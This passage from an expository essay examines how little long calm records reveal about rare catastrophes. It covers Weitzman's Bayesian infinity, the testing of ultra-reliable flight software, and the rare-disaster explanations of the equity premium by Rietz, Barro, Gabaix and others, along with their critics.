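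More data bring the two distributions closer together in the middle, but not far out in the tail. Under the t distribution, the probability of a collapse shrinks as a power of its size. In the usual model of preferences, the value of a little extra consumption rises exponentially with the size of the collapse (measured in logarithms), because people with almost nothing need it so badly. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the calculation gives an infinite value to an asset that pays a fixed amount in every state of the world, whether the sample has 50 observations or 50,000.

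In the draft *A Unified Bayesian Theory of Equity "Puzzles"*, Weitzman (2005) kept the answer finite by ruling out variances above some ceiling. For a record of any finite length, a high enough ceiling can produce an equity premium of any size. But if the ceiling stays fixed while the record grows, its influence eventually disappears. Weitzman accepted this but thought it didn't help, because nobody knows where the ceiling should be. The ceiling describes what people might have believed before they saw any data, which a researcher can now only imagine.

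The economist John Quiggin had already doubted an early version of the argument in *Marty Weitzman on the equity premium* (2004), a post on the blog Crooked Timber. Without having checked the mathematics, he accepted that Bayesian expectations would amplify other departures from the standard model, but questioned whether they could explain the whole premium once the prior put sensible limits on long-run growth.

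In *Do subjective expectations explain asset pricing puzzles?*, Bakshi and Skoulakis (2010) gave a more detailed reply, using a version of Weitzman's model with realistic priors about how much consumption growth varies. They found that it could match the historical premium only with implausible uncertainty. The implausible and realistic priors implied almost the same probability of a consumption disaster but had opposite implications for asset prices. This is a serious problem for Weitzman's explanation of the premium, since even a very long record of disasters could hardly show which prior investors hold. But it supports the narrower point that the answer can depend more on the prior than on the data.

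Weitzman later applied similar reasoning to climate change in his Dismal Theorem. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, stressed that the expected loss is infinite only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. The infinity comes from letting losses and their value grow without end, so it is weak evidence that any actual risk deserves unlimited spending. A finite loss can still be far larger than one estimated from the record.

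### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. American guidance for civil airliners required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. It formally excluded software faults, though a crash caused by a programming error is just as dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing it would take to establish such a rate.

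They considered a program that has run for T hours without failing, and an observer who begins with no useful beliefs about its failure rate. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

T / (T + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running as long again as it already has. It must run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failing before the observer can expect an even chance of another billion. With a Jeffreys prior, the same even chance still requires about 38,000 years. The rule of three requires three billion hours without failure to bound the failure rate at one in a billion per hour. As Littlewood and Strigini said, the choice of how to represent ignorance cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

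Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a stricter target than one failure in a billion hours. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With ten copies, the first failure would come after about 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 copies, after 114 years. Reliably distinguishing this system from one ten times worse would require about three failures, which would take about 340 years even with 10,000 copies.

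An airline fleet accumulates hours faster than a laboratory, but it exposes passengers to the risk being measured. Littlewood and Strigini noted that at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure in 30 years, which implies roughly 100 million hours of flight. If the fleet had no failures in that time, the rule of three would give an upper bound of three failures in 100 million hours, still 30 times the required rate.

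Finding and fixing faults during the test does not avoid the problem, because the faults that appear most often tend to be found first. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. Reaching the first estimate took 22 times that much running time in testing, and reaching the second took 70 times that much. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the failure-free hours before it are evidence about a slightly different program.

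<!-- -->

Regulators have mostly avoided relying on such numbers. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cited set no numerical requirement for the probability of software errors, because no method could estimate it with enough confidence. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

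### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini found that someone who tests a program for only 1,000 hours without a failure can expect a million more failure-free hours only if they essentially believed this before testing. Engineers can seldom justify a complete prior, but they may have grounds for part of one, such as a 50 percent chance that a simple program has no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed later, requires only that partial belief. It considers every prior consistent with the belief and gives the worst result.

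Suppose the program has passed n trials, and the engineers have no view about what p would be if the program had faults. The worst case is an intermediate p, because a program with a very high p would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a very low p would do little harm. For 50 trials the worst value is about 2.5 percent. Given the 50 successes and the chance that the program is perfect, the probability of failure on the next trial is at most 0.55 percent. Even this worst case is lower than the 1.0 percent from a Jeffreys prior.

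The program also has at least an 83 percent chance of passing as many trials again, compared with 50 percent for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer. But this minimum falls as the number of future trials grows beyond the number already passed, and it eventually returns to the original 50 percent. A short test therefore cannot support a claim about a billion hours unless the engineers were already nearly sure that the program was perfect.

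The method also requires a defensible initial belief. If the initial chance of perfection is 10 percent instead of 50, the guaranteed minimum probability of passing as many trials again drops to 48 percent. A mathematical proof that a program is correct could justify a high initial figure, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that proofs can contain errors and that they apply to a formal description rather than the actual product. A 50 percent chance that a currency peg will never break seems even harder to justify.

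### Where the assumptions fail

The simple bounds all assume that p stays constant. If the annual risk doubled from each decade to the next, 50 calm years would allow a current risk of nearly 15 percent, rather than 5.8 percent, because the risk was lower in the earlier decades. Blanco's estimates for the peso rose steeply in the months before the 1976 devaluation, so the peg's early years were a poor guide to the risk in its last one. A program's failure rate can also change when people use it differently. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to convert results from one environment into predictions for another.

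The bounds also assume that trials are independent. Ten countries observed for 50 years provide 500 trials, and a bound of 0.6 percent a year, only if disasters strike each country independently. If a disaster would strike all ten together, there are only 50 trials, and the bound is 5.8 percent again. The same problem arises in software. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Engineers had hoped that such versions would fail independently, so that a majority vote among them would be extremely reliable.

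The third assumption is a correct count of the exposure, the number of times the event could have occurred. Flight software is most likely to cause an accident during takeoff or landing, so 10,000 hours of one-hour flights test it much more thoroughly than 10,000 hours of ten-hour flights. The bound also depends on when the record starts. If the 50 calm years began just after a disaster, including the disaster year raises the bound from 5.8 to about 9 percent. If the record survives only because no disaster occurred, it would look calm whatever the risk had been, so the formula does not apply.

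Sometimes a record of many calm years contains few trials. An emergency shutdown system in a nuclear reactor has to work only when something else goes wrong. If that has happened twice in 50 years, and the system worked both times, the record contains two trials. The 95 percent upper bound on the system's chance of failing the next time is 78 percent.

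## Rare disasters as an explanation of the equity premium

American shares have a long record with few disasters in it. Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, calculated that between 1889 and 1978 shares returned an average of 6.98 percent a year after inflation, while short-term government bills and similar safe loans returned 0.80 percent. The difference, 6.18 percentage points, is the equity premium. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, found an average premium of about 7 percentage points a year across the G7 countries.

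Shares are riskier than bills, so economists expected some premium. They could not explain one this large.

### The size of the puzzle

In the standard model, a risky asset is one that does badly when people are poor, because a little extra consumption is worth most to them then. The strength of this effect depends on relative risk aversion, γ. When consumption falls by 1 percent, the value of a little more of it rises by about γ percent. If the return on shares rises and falls one for one with consumption, the premium is

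γ × σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth. In the calm decades after 1954, σ was about 2 percent in rich countries. With a γ of 4, the model gives 4 × 0.02², or 0.16 points a year.

To reach 7 points by raising γ alone, γ would have to be 175. Someone with a γ of 4 is already cautious, and would refuse a coin toss that risked a permanent 21 percent cut in consumption, however large the prize. At a γ of 175, they would refuse the toss even if it risked a cut of only 0.4 percent. Alternatively, γ could stay at 4 if σ were 13 percent, but consumption has never been that unstable in normal times.

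A high γ also makes the model's interest rate too high. People with a high γ dislike uneven consumption, so in a growing economy they want to borrow against their higher future income, and interest rates must rise until people no longer want to borrow. With a γ of 4, the model gives bills a real return of 12.7 percent, but the actual return is below 2 percent. Mehra and Prescott allowed γ to take any value up to 10 but required a bill return between 0 and 4 percent. Even with a σ of 3.6 percent, the higher value from the full American record, the largest premium they could produce was 0.35 percentage points. They concluded that a successful model would probably need some friction, such as trading costs or limits on borrowing.

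### Rietz's crashes

Mehra and Prescott had assumed that growth was always a little above or a little below average. Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, kept their model but added a small chance each year of a crash. After a crash, growth returns to normal, but the loss is not recovered at once.

Rietz tried three sizes of crash. If output halves, a crash probability of 0.3 percent a year and a γ of 5.3 give a premium of 6.15 percentage points and a bill return of 0.89 percent, both close to the American averages. If output falls by a quarter, matching those averages requires a probability of about 1.4 percent and a γ of nearly 9. If a crash destroys about 98 percent of output, a probability of 0.01 percent is enough, with a γ of only 1.6.

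Rietz also required the model's consumption growth, crashes included, to match the average and variance of the American record. This limits how likely a crash can be, to about 0.4 percent a year for one that halves output. But a record without such a crash understates the true variance, as in the peso problem, so the limit is probably too strict.

A greater weakness was that Rietz had no evidence that crashes of these sizes were as likely as the model needed. Mehra and Prescott asked for such evidence in a reply the same year.

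### Sixty disasters in a century

Barro looked for disasters in the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures on output per person, which covered 35 countries: 20 members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), eight in Latin America and seven in Asia. He measured each fall over however many years it lasted and found 60 of at least 15 percent in the twentieth century. Dividing 60 by 3,500 (35 countries times 100 years) gives a probability of 1.7 percent a year.

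The falls in output ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent. Germany and Greece each lost 64 percent of their output around the Second World War, and the United States lost 31 percent between 1929 and 1933. Barro excluded five falls that came just after wars, including one of 28 percent in the United States. These five mostly reflected the end of military spending, and nearly all of them left consumers no poorer.

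Standard tests did not reject a normal distribution for growth in the G7 countries between 1954 and 2004, but they rejected it for every country when the sample began in 1890. A researcher with only the later sample would have had no statistical reason to suspect that growth could collapse.

The 60 disasters are weaker evidence than 60 independent events would be, because 47 of them belong to the two world wars or the Great Depression. Barro noted that counting only those three global shocks would give a frequency of 3 percent a year. But three events in a century are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6 to 9 percent a year.

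### From a disaster to a premium

Barro's model is an economy of fruit trees. The number of trees is fixed and nobody can store the fruit, so people consume each year's harvest. A share is a claim on a future harvest. The logarithm of the harvest, A, changes from one year to the next by

log A(t+1) − log A(t) = g + u + v.

Here g is steady growth and u is an ordinary surprise with standard deviation σ. The last term, v, is zero in most years. With probability p, a disaster shrinks the harvest by a fraction b, and v is log(1 − b). Normal growth then resumes from the lower level, so the loss is permanent.

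The next step is to value the loss. After a fall of b, a little extra consumption is worth (1 − b)^−γ times as much as before. Investors therefore price assets as though a disaster had probability p × (1 − b)^−γ instead of p. A share loses the fraction b in a disaster, so in calm years it must return more than a perfectly safe asset by

p × b × (1 − b)^−γ,

in addition to the γ × σ² for ordinary risk. Otherwise nobody would hold it.

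Government bills are not perfectly safe, however. During the Depression, shares lost an average of 15.3 percent a year after inflation in the countries with data, while bills gained 7.5 percent. In the First World War, shares lost 16.0 percent a year and bills lost 9.0 percent. In the Second, shares lost 13.5 percent and bills lost 18.0 percent. Governments rarely refused to pay, but high inflation had much the same effect. Barro treated 25 of the 60 disasters as partial defaults, so he set the probability of default in a disaster, q, at 0.4. He also assumed that in a default, bill owners lose the same fraction, b, as shareholders. Shares then do worse than bills only in the other 60 percent of disasters, which multiplies the disaster term by 1 − q.

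Writing E for an average over disasters of different sizes, the premium in a sample without disasters is

γσ² + p(1 − q) × E[b(1 − b)^−γ].

The premium over all possible outcomes is a little lower, because it also counts the losses:

γσ² + p(1 − q) × E[b(1 − b)^−γ − b].

Barro writes b(1 − b)^−γ in the equivalent form (1 − b)^−γ − (1 − b)^(1−γ).

### Why the largest disasters dominate

Suppose that p is 1.7 percent, q is 0.4 and γ is 4, and that every disaster is the same size. The second formula then gives these results:

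| Size of every disaster | Value of extra consumption afterwards | Disaster part of the premium |
|---|---|---|
| 29 percent | 3.9 times as high | 0.87 points a year |
| 40 percent | 7.7 times as high | 2.7 points a year |
| 64 percent | 59.5 times as high | 38 points a year |

The largest of these disasters is about twice the size of the smallest but adds 44 times as much to the premium. With the actual mixture of sizes, Barro's formula gives a premium of 3.6 points. If every disaster were the average size of 29 percent, the formula would give only about 1 point, and disasters would seem unable to explain the equity premium. A single size would have to be about 42 percent to give 3.6 points.

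Applying the formula to each of the 60 disasters separately shows that the ten largest, all of at least 45 percent, account for about 85 percent of the disaster part of the premium. All ten happened around the Second World War, so Barro's result depends mostly on that war. Germany and Greece alone account for 37 percent. The 16 disasters of the Great Depression, the kind of crash Rietz had suggested, contribute only about 5 percent.

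Companies also borrow, and lenders get paid first, so shares are riskier than the harvest itself. American companies had about 50 cents of debt for every dollar of shareholders' money. That multiplies the premium by 1.5, from 3.6 to 5.4 points, fairly close to the observed 7. The possibility of disaster also makes people want safer savings, so the expected return on bills falls from 12.7 to 3.5 percent, which is still too high but much closer to the actual figure.

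The match is sensitive to the assumptions. Lowering γ from 4 to 3 cuts the premium including company debt from 5.4 to 2.4 points, with bills returning 6.1 percent. Raising the disaster probability p to 2.5 percent lifts the premium to 7.8 points. Barro needed either a γ of 4.3 or a p of 2.2 percent to reach exactly 7 points, and both values are plausible and close to the starting ones.

The treatment of default matters more than any of these. Barro assumed that default is equally likely in small and large disasters. But the 25 disasters he counted as defaults were Spain's civil war and the world-war disasters outside Latin America, and they include all ten of the largest. If bills lost as much as shares in those 25 cases, the premium before accounting for company debt would fall from 3.6 to about 0.6 percentage points. The true figure could be well above that, because Barro had returns on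 both shares and bills for only a few of the countries. Still, the explanation works only if bills protected their owners in at least some of the worst disasters, and the wartime returns provide little evidence that they did.

### Compensation and missing losses

Rietz wrote that shareholders had been "compensated for the crashes that happened not to occur". Their compensation, like the 1.5 a month from the insurance contract, combines a risk premium with a peso effect, which lasts only while the sample contains no losses. For shares, the two parts differ greatly in size.

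Barro gives one formula for the equity premium in a sample without disasters and another for the premium in a sample with its full share of them. The first exceeds the second by p(1 − q) times the average size of a disaster, which is 0.017 × 0.6 × 0.29, or about 0.3 points a year. Before company debt is included, the premium in a disaster-free sample is about 3.9 points. Of these, 0.16 points compensate investors for ordinary risk and 3.4 points for disaster risk. Only the remaining 0.3 points would disappear if the sample contained its full share of disasters. With company debt included, that figure rises to about 0.4 points, out of a premium of 5.9.

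The economist John Campbell pointed out that Rietz's disasters create a peso problem when a sample lacks them. Barro agreed, but found that the effect "turns out not to be quantitatively so important". This is because disasters strike when everyone is poor, so each unit of output lost in a disaster counts, on average, for nearly 13 times as much as a unit lost in normal times. Investors therefore demand far more compensation than their average loss. The whole discount on the Mexican peso, by contrast, could have been the average loss.

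A lucky sample is therefore a poor explanation of the equity premium. If Barro's model is right, American shareholders earned slightly more than they could have expected, but shares would have beaten bills by almost as much in a century with the normal number of disasters, so correcting the average return for missing disasters would leave nearly all of the puzzle.

In a sample without disasters, the standard deviation of consumption growth appears to be only 2 percent a year, while the true figure in Barro's model is 4.6 percent. An economist who used the true figure but assumed a normal distribution would still get a premium of only 0.84 points from γσ², because the variance does not reflect how much worse a 64 percent fall is than several smaller ones. Solving the puzzle this way requires knowing how large disasters can be, as well as how much consumption varies on average.

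Barro's historical returns are weak evidence that leaving disasters out of a sample has little effect on the measured equity premium. In the G7 countries, the average premium was 7.0 percentage points between 1954 and 2004, when there were no disasters, and 7.2 points in longer samples, most of which include at least one world war. Shares and bills each returned between 1.6 and 1.8 points less in the longer samples, so the gap between them hardly changed. The evidence is weak because share returns vary so much that even fifty-year averages are imprecise. The longer samples also omit some of the worst years, since the German series lacks figures for 1945 and for 1923 and 1924, around the peak of the hyperinflation.

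The same reasoning can apply to assets that do well in disasters. Barro cites Peter Kugler and Beatrice Weder, who observed that Swiss franc deposits had earned less in the long run than deposits in other major currencies, after adjusting for exchange-rate changes. They suggested that investors accepted the low return because they expected the franc would rise if a major war broke out. No such war occurred in the sample, so investors appear to have given up returns for protection they did not use.

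### Better data on disasters

Barro's first data had two problems. The model concerns consumption, but Maddison's figures cover only GDP, and the two can move in opposite directions. In Britain, GDP rose during both world wars as military spending grew, while consumption fell sharply. Maddison had also filled gaps with doubtful assumptions, often in the years when a disaster was most likely. His figures for Belgium in both wars followed France's, and his figures for Mexico show smooth growth through the revolution that began in 1910.

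Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, rebuilt much of the record and added data on consumption. They left out Malaysia and Singapore, whose figures stop during the Second World War, because counting only the years with data would have made disasters look rarer than they were. They lowered the threshold for a disaster to a fall of 10 percent. They found 95 such falls in consumption across 24 countries and 152 in GDP across 36, which implies a disaster probability of about 3.5 percent a year. The average fall was 21 to 22 percent and lasted about three and a half years.

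The new data also help explain why American economists found the premium so puzzling. Barro and Ursúa tested consumption growth since 1870 in 21 countries for normality, and only the United States passed. Mehra and Prescott had therefore posed their puzzle with data from a country whose history showed unusually little sign of disaster.

Barro and Ursúa could match a premium of about 7 points with a γ of 3.5, lower than the 4.3 Barro had needed. The doubled disaster probability explains little of the difference, because the additional disasters are mostly small. When Barro added 21 falls of 10 to 14 percent to his original list, the premium rose by only 0.03 points. Part of the difference comes from the later formula, which treats bills as safe. Leaving out default would by itself have lowered the γ needed with Barro's original 60 disasters from 4.3 to about 3.7.

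The result held up under several changes to the method, but not when Barro and Ursúa limited the sample to disasters unrelated to war. This is unsurprising, because much of Barro's original premium came from the Second World War. Someone who believes that wars on that scale are no longer possible should therefore doubt that disasters can justify today's premium, even if they explain the past premium.

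In their review of this research, *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, Barro and Ursúa (2011) extended the record to 28 countries for consumption and 40 for GDP. The additions included some of the worst disasters known, such as the 71 percent fall in Russian consumption during the First World War and the revolution and civil war that followed.

The review also describes a way to allow for disasters worse than any on record. Barro and Tao Jin had fitted a curve to the observed disaster sizes. If z is the ratio of normal consumption to consumption in a disaster, 1/(1 − b), then on this curve the chance of a disaster with z above a large value x is proportional to x^−α. They estimated α at 4.2 for consumption. Because the curve allows for disasters larger than any observed, a γ of only 3.0 is needed to match the premium.

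The curve makes the answer more fragile, however, because the average value of extra consumption after a disaster, z^γ, is finite only if γ is less than α. This is a version of Weitzman's infinity, though here the tail comes from the sizes of real disasters. The estimate of α has a standard error of 0.9. If the true value were one standard error lower, at 3.3, a γ of 3.5 would imply an infinite premium. Even records from dozens of countries do not establish the shape of the tail precisely enough to rule this out.

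### When the fear of disaster changes

Barro's basic model also greatly understates how much share returns vary. The ratio of share prices to company earnings is constant in the model, so without company debt, share returns vary no more than output does. Their standard deviation is about 4.6 percent a year in the model, but it was about 23 percent in the G7 countries. The model leaves out the large rises and falls in share prices that happen in years without disasters.

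Changes in investors' fear of disaster could explain why the price-earnings ratio moves. Barro estimated that the disaster probability, p, would have to vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.34 percentage points a year to produce the observed changes in the ratio. But in this model share prices rise when disaster becomes more likely, which few investors would expect. If p rises from 1.7 to 2.5 percent, the ratio climbs from 19.6 to 37.0. This happens because frightened people save more, and with a γ of 4 their desire for savings of every kind outweighs their dislike of shares.

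The model does better with interest rates. If war makes people more afraid of further disasters, the real return on bills should fall. Barro estimated that expected real rates in the United States fell from 2.6 percent in 1914 to −5.7 percent in 1918, and were −6.8 percent in 1942. Most economic models predict that real rates will rise in wartime because governments borrow heavily. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because nobody surveyed expected inflation in those years and Barro had to infer it from past inflation. Patriotic saving and rationing could also have kept rates low.

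*Variable Rare Disasters* (Gabaix, 2012) avoided the problem with share prices by keeping the probability of disaster constant and varying how much value shares would lose in one. In a typical year, investors expect shares to keep 66 percent of their value in a disaster. Disasters have a probability of 3.63 percent a year, but investors fear being poor, so they price shares as if it were 19.2 percent. If they become more pessimistic and expect shares to keep only 56 percent, the 10-point drop lowers the measure of safety on which share prices depend by 1.92 points. Because investors expect their pessimism to fade by about 13 percent a year, share prices fall by about 11 percent.

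Shares bought after such a fall earn more on average, which matches the tendency of returns to be higher when prices are low relative to dividends. Gabaix's model reproduces this pattern and several others, including the high price of insurance against market crashes. But it relies on large changes in an expectation that nobody can observe directly. Gabaix defended the size of these changes by noting that the actual outcomes of disasters varied even more widely. That makes such large changes possible, but it is not evidence that investors' expectations changed in this way.

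Gabaix's model gives a second estimate of the peso effect. The premium is 6.5 points in a sample without disasters and 5.3 points overall, so missing disasters account for 1.2 points, nearly a fifth of the premium in the disaster-free sample. This is four times Barro's figure before adjusting for company debt. Disasters in Gabaix's model are about twice as likely as in Barro's, bills do not default, and a typical disaster costs shareholders 34 percent. The peso effect is therefore not always negligible, but compensation for risk is by far the larger part of the premium in both models.

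Wachter (2008), in *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?*, let the probability of disaster change over time. It averages 3.55 percent a year and tends to return to that level, but becomes more volatile as it rises. Disasters are unlikely most of the time, but occasionally become much more probable. Wachter suggested autumn 2008, when people talked of a second Great Depression, as an example of such a period.

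Wachter changed the preferences in the model so that share prices fall when the danger of a disaster increases. In Barro's model, γ measures both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to move consumption from one year to another. Wachter used a separate parameter for each. People can then dislike risk just as much but be more willing to shift consumption over time, so a greater danger lowers interest rates less than in Barro's model, and share prices fall.

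If the probability of a disaster changes over time, shareholders can lose money when a disaster becomes more likely as well as when one happens. They require compensation for this second kind of loss too, since it comes with worse prospects for the future, and this makes the equity premium higher than it would be if the probability never changed. A sample of share prices with no disaster in it can contain many losses of this second kind, so in Wachter's model it holds some information about how much investors fear a disaster. Economists have tried to measure this fear using the prices of options, contracts that can insure against a crash.

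Wachter acknowledged that a single changing disaster probability makes interest rates and the ratio of share prices to dividends move in perfect opposition, which they do not do in reality. Gabaix's model avoids this by letting assets differ in how they would fare in a disaster, but it requires more quantities that nobody can observe.

### How much risk aversion the explanation needs

More recent work has somewhat weakened the basic explanation. *Rare Events and Long-Run Risks* (Barro and Jin, 2021) uses consumption data from 42 economies, with 4,814 yearly observations ending in 2012. Its model allows disasters to last several years and countries to recover part of what they lost. It also includes slow changes in the long-run growth rate and its volatility, which other economists had proposed as a rival explanation of the premium.

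Barro and Jin could match the average returns on shares and bills only with a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of about 6. They needed such a high value mainly because people expect to regain part of their losses after a disaster. Such losses frighten investors less than permanent ones, so investors must be more risk-averse to demand the same premium. An earlier model with partial recoveries needed a γ of 6.4 for the same reason.

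Disasters still accounted for most of the premium, while the slow changes in growth made a moderate contribution. Models that rely on those changes alone have needed a γ of about 10. Barro and Jin also inferred from the data when the world was in a disaster, instead of applying a fixed threshold. They identified the two world wars, the Great Depression and possibly the influenza epidemic of 1918 to 1920 as disasters, but not the financial crisis of 2008.

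A γ of 6 is just outside the usual range of 2 to 5, so whether it is too high is partly a matter of judgment. A person with a γ of 6 would refuse a coin toss that risked permanently losing 13 percent of their consumption, however large the prize. For a γ of 4, the corresponding loss is 21 percent. A γ of 6 therefore implies great caution, but it is much more plausible than the 175 that the standard model needs without disasters.

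## Objections to the disaster explanation, and the replies

Few economists took up Rietz's idea at first. In *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, Barro (2005) wrote that this neglect was perhaps as puzzling as the premium itself. The survey *Disaster Risk and Its Implications for Asset Pricing* later described the disaster framework as "a leading contender" to explain the stock market and interest rates. Early critics doubted that such disasters were plausible, while later ones accept the historical record but argue that Barro misread it or that no record could test the theory.

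### Should interest rates have moved?

Mehra and Prescott replied to Rietz in the same journal issue as his paper, explaining why they did not consider the puzzle solved, and restated their objections in a 2003 survey. They wrote that with a γ of 10, Rietz's model requires a 1-in-100 chance each year that consumption will fall by 25 percent, and that the American data contain no such fall. They also questioned a γ as high as 10, according to *Solving the Equity Risk Premium Puzzle* (2016), although it was the top of the range they had allowed in 1985.

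The absence of the fall Rietz assumed is weak evidence against his explanation. If such a fall has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, there is a 37 percent chance of a century without one. Barro later found that larger falls had happened in other countries.

Their argument about interest rates is harder to answer. People who fear a disaster want safe savings, so the return on a safe asset falls when the danger rises. In the standard model it falls by

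p × [(1 − b)^−γ − 1].

For a 25 percent fall and a γ of 10, the term in brackets is about 17. If people came to believe that the yearly probability of disaster was 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the real interest rate should rise by more than 8 percentage points. Mehra and Prescott named periods in which beliefs must have changed. Fear of another depression was probably high just after the Second World War and then faded. Nobody could have feared nuclear war much before 1945, and people must have feared it more before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 than after it. If real interest rates had moved with these beliefs, that would have supported Rietz, but Mehra and Prescott wrote that the rates had not done so.

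Barro replied that real rates did fall sharply during the two world wars. In his model, each percentage-point rise in the perceived probability of disaster lowers the bill return by about 5.4 points. His estimated fall of 8.3 points between 1914 and 1918 would therefore require that probability to rise by about 1.5 percentage points, which is believable during a world war. Barro added that this explanation works even though share prices also tended to be low relative to earnings in wartime. Those low prices are hard to reconcile with his basic 2006 model, in which a higher probability of disaster raises share prices, but the preferences assumed in Wachter's model remove the conflict.

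The reply does not cover the Cold War. One possible answer is that a full nuclear war might leave no government to repay its bills, so fear of one would give people no reason to buy them. This would explain why interest rates did not respond, but it also means that nuclear war cannot be one of the disasters behind the equity premium, since a disaster contributes to the premium only if bills do better than shares during it. The test is also weak evidence for either side, because nobody measured how much danger people perceived. Mehra and Prescott, like Barro, inferred it from the history of the period.

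### Letting the data choose the probabilities

Ghosh and Julliard (2012) concluded in *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* that rare events probably cannot explain it. They began with a test that allows for a sample with too few disasters.

In the standard model, an investor should not be able to gain by moving a little money from bills to shares. This means that

(C(t)/C(t−1))^−γ × R(t)

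should average zero, where C is consumption and R is the return on shares minus the return on bills. The first term gives more weight to returns in years when people became poorer. Economists usually count every year equally when they take this average. If disasters struck less often in the sample than their true probability, the disaster years then count for too little, and γ has to be too high to make up for it.

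Suppose that shares beat bills by 8 points in 95 years out of 100, when consumption is flat, and trail them by 25 points in the other five, when consumption falls by 10 percent. With a γ of 4, the average is 5.7 points, far from zero. Raising γ to 17 would bring it to zero, and so would keeping γ at 4 and treating bad years as having a probability of 17 percent instead of 5. Ghosh and Julliard allowed both. For any γ, their method finds the probabilities closest to equal weights that satisfy the equation, then measures how improbable the actual record would be under them.

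For American data from 1929 to 2009, the best estimate of γ was 28.5. Letting the probabilities vary does not change this estimate, because with one return to explain, a γ of 28.5 satisfies the equation when every year is weighted equally, and no other weights fit the record better. The weights do matter when testing lower values, but the test rejected a γ of 10 even with the most favorable ones. Ghosh and Julliard put the probability that γ is 10 or less at 1.7 percent. British data gave similar results. Estimates for seven other countries ranged from 19 to 310, but these samples overlap in time and are not independent evidence.

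The method can only reweight years that are in the sample. It can count 1931 three times, but it cannot add a collapse worse than any the United States has had, which is the kind of event a peso problem concerns. Ghosh and Julliard simulated samples from Barro's distribution of disasters and found that an estimate as high as 28.5 would arise only about 4 percent of the time if the true γ were below 10. That percentage looks low, because at Barro's rate a quarter of all 80-year samples would contain no disaster, and reweighting cannot help with those.

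### Fifty-eight other Depressions

Ghosh and Julliard's next experiment dealt with the missing collapse more directly. They used Barro and Ursúa's list of 58 episodes, from 25 countries, in which a stock market crash coincided with a fall of at least 10 percent in consumption or output. For each episode, they replaced the four years of the Great Depression in the American data with that episode, keeping the episode's length, fall in consumption and loss on shares, and then estimated γ.

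None of the 58 estimates of γ was below 10, and the median was about 41. Two-thirds were higher than the estimate from the actual American data, which suggests that the Depression was already worse than most of the disasters that replaced it. The United States was therefore not especially lucky to have had the Depression instead of another country's disaster. The evidence against low values of γ is weaker than the estimates alone suggest, because in six of the 58 samples the test could not reject a γ of 10 or less at the 10 percent level.

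Barro's calculation does not depend on a single disaster in 80 years, so Ghosh and Julliard also combined the calm American years with all 58 episodes and varied how often disasters occurred. At Barro's frequency of 1.7 percent a year, γ was in the mid-twenties. It would fall to 10 only if a disaster started every 10.4 years, and to 4 only if one started every 6.6 years.

They then made one change, compressing each disaster into a single year, as Barro had done, instead of spreading it over the years it had actually lasted. At a disaster frequency of 1.7 percent, the estimate of γ fell to about 4, Barro's figure. The economist George Constantinides had criticized Barro and Ursúa for the same compression in 2008.

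The timing matters because the value of extra consumption rises so steeply with the size of a fall. Take a 40 percent fall in both consumption and share values, with a γ of 4, a probability of 1.7 percent and perfectly safe bills:

| How the 40 percent fall happens | Value of extra consumption after each year's fall | Addition to the premium |
|---|---|---|
| In one year | 7.7 times as high as a year earlier | 4.6 points a year |
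| Over four years, 12 percent each year | 1.7 times as high as a year earlier | 0.5 points a year |

The total loss is the same in both rows, but spreading it out removes almost nine-tenths of the premium. In the slow disaster, an investor who loses 12 percent on shares is only 12 percent poorer than the year before.

### Slow disasters and sudden crashes

The second row treats each year's fall in consumption as a separate surprise, but investors can infer from the first bad year of a war or depression that more are likely. If share prices drop as a result, most of shareholders' losses come at the start, even if consumption declines slowly.

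Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa (2013) built a model of this kind in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*. They used more than a century of consumption data from 24 countries and allowed disasters to last for years, strike several countries together and be followed by recoveries. In a 2010 draft, they estimated that a country has a 1.7 percent chance of entering a disaster each year and that disasters last 6.5 years on average. Consumption falls by about 30 percent, and countries eventually regain roughly half of that.

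Whether share prices crash when a disaster begins depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to move consumption between years. With an elasticity of 2, a one-point rise in the interest rate raises planned consumption growth by two points. In the standard model the elasticity must equal 1/γ, so a γ of 4 means an elasticity of only 0.25, which is too low for share prices to fall on bad news. Nakamura and colleagues, like Wachter before them, set the two numbers separately. They concluded that only a large elasticity can explain why stock markets crash when disasters begin. With an elasticity of 2, they matched the equity premium with a γ of 6.4.

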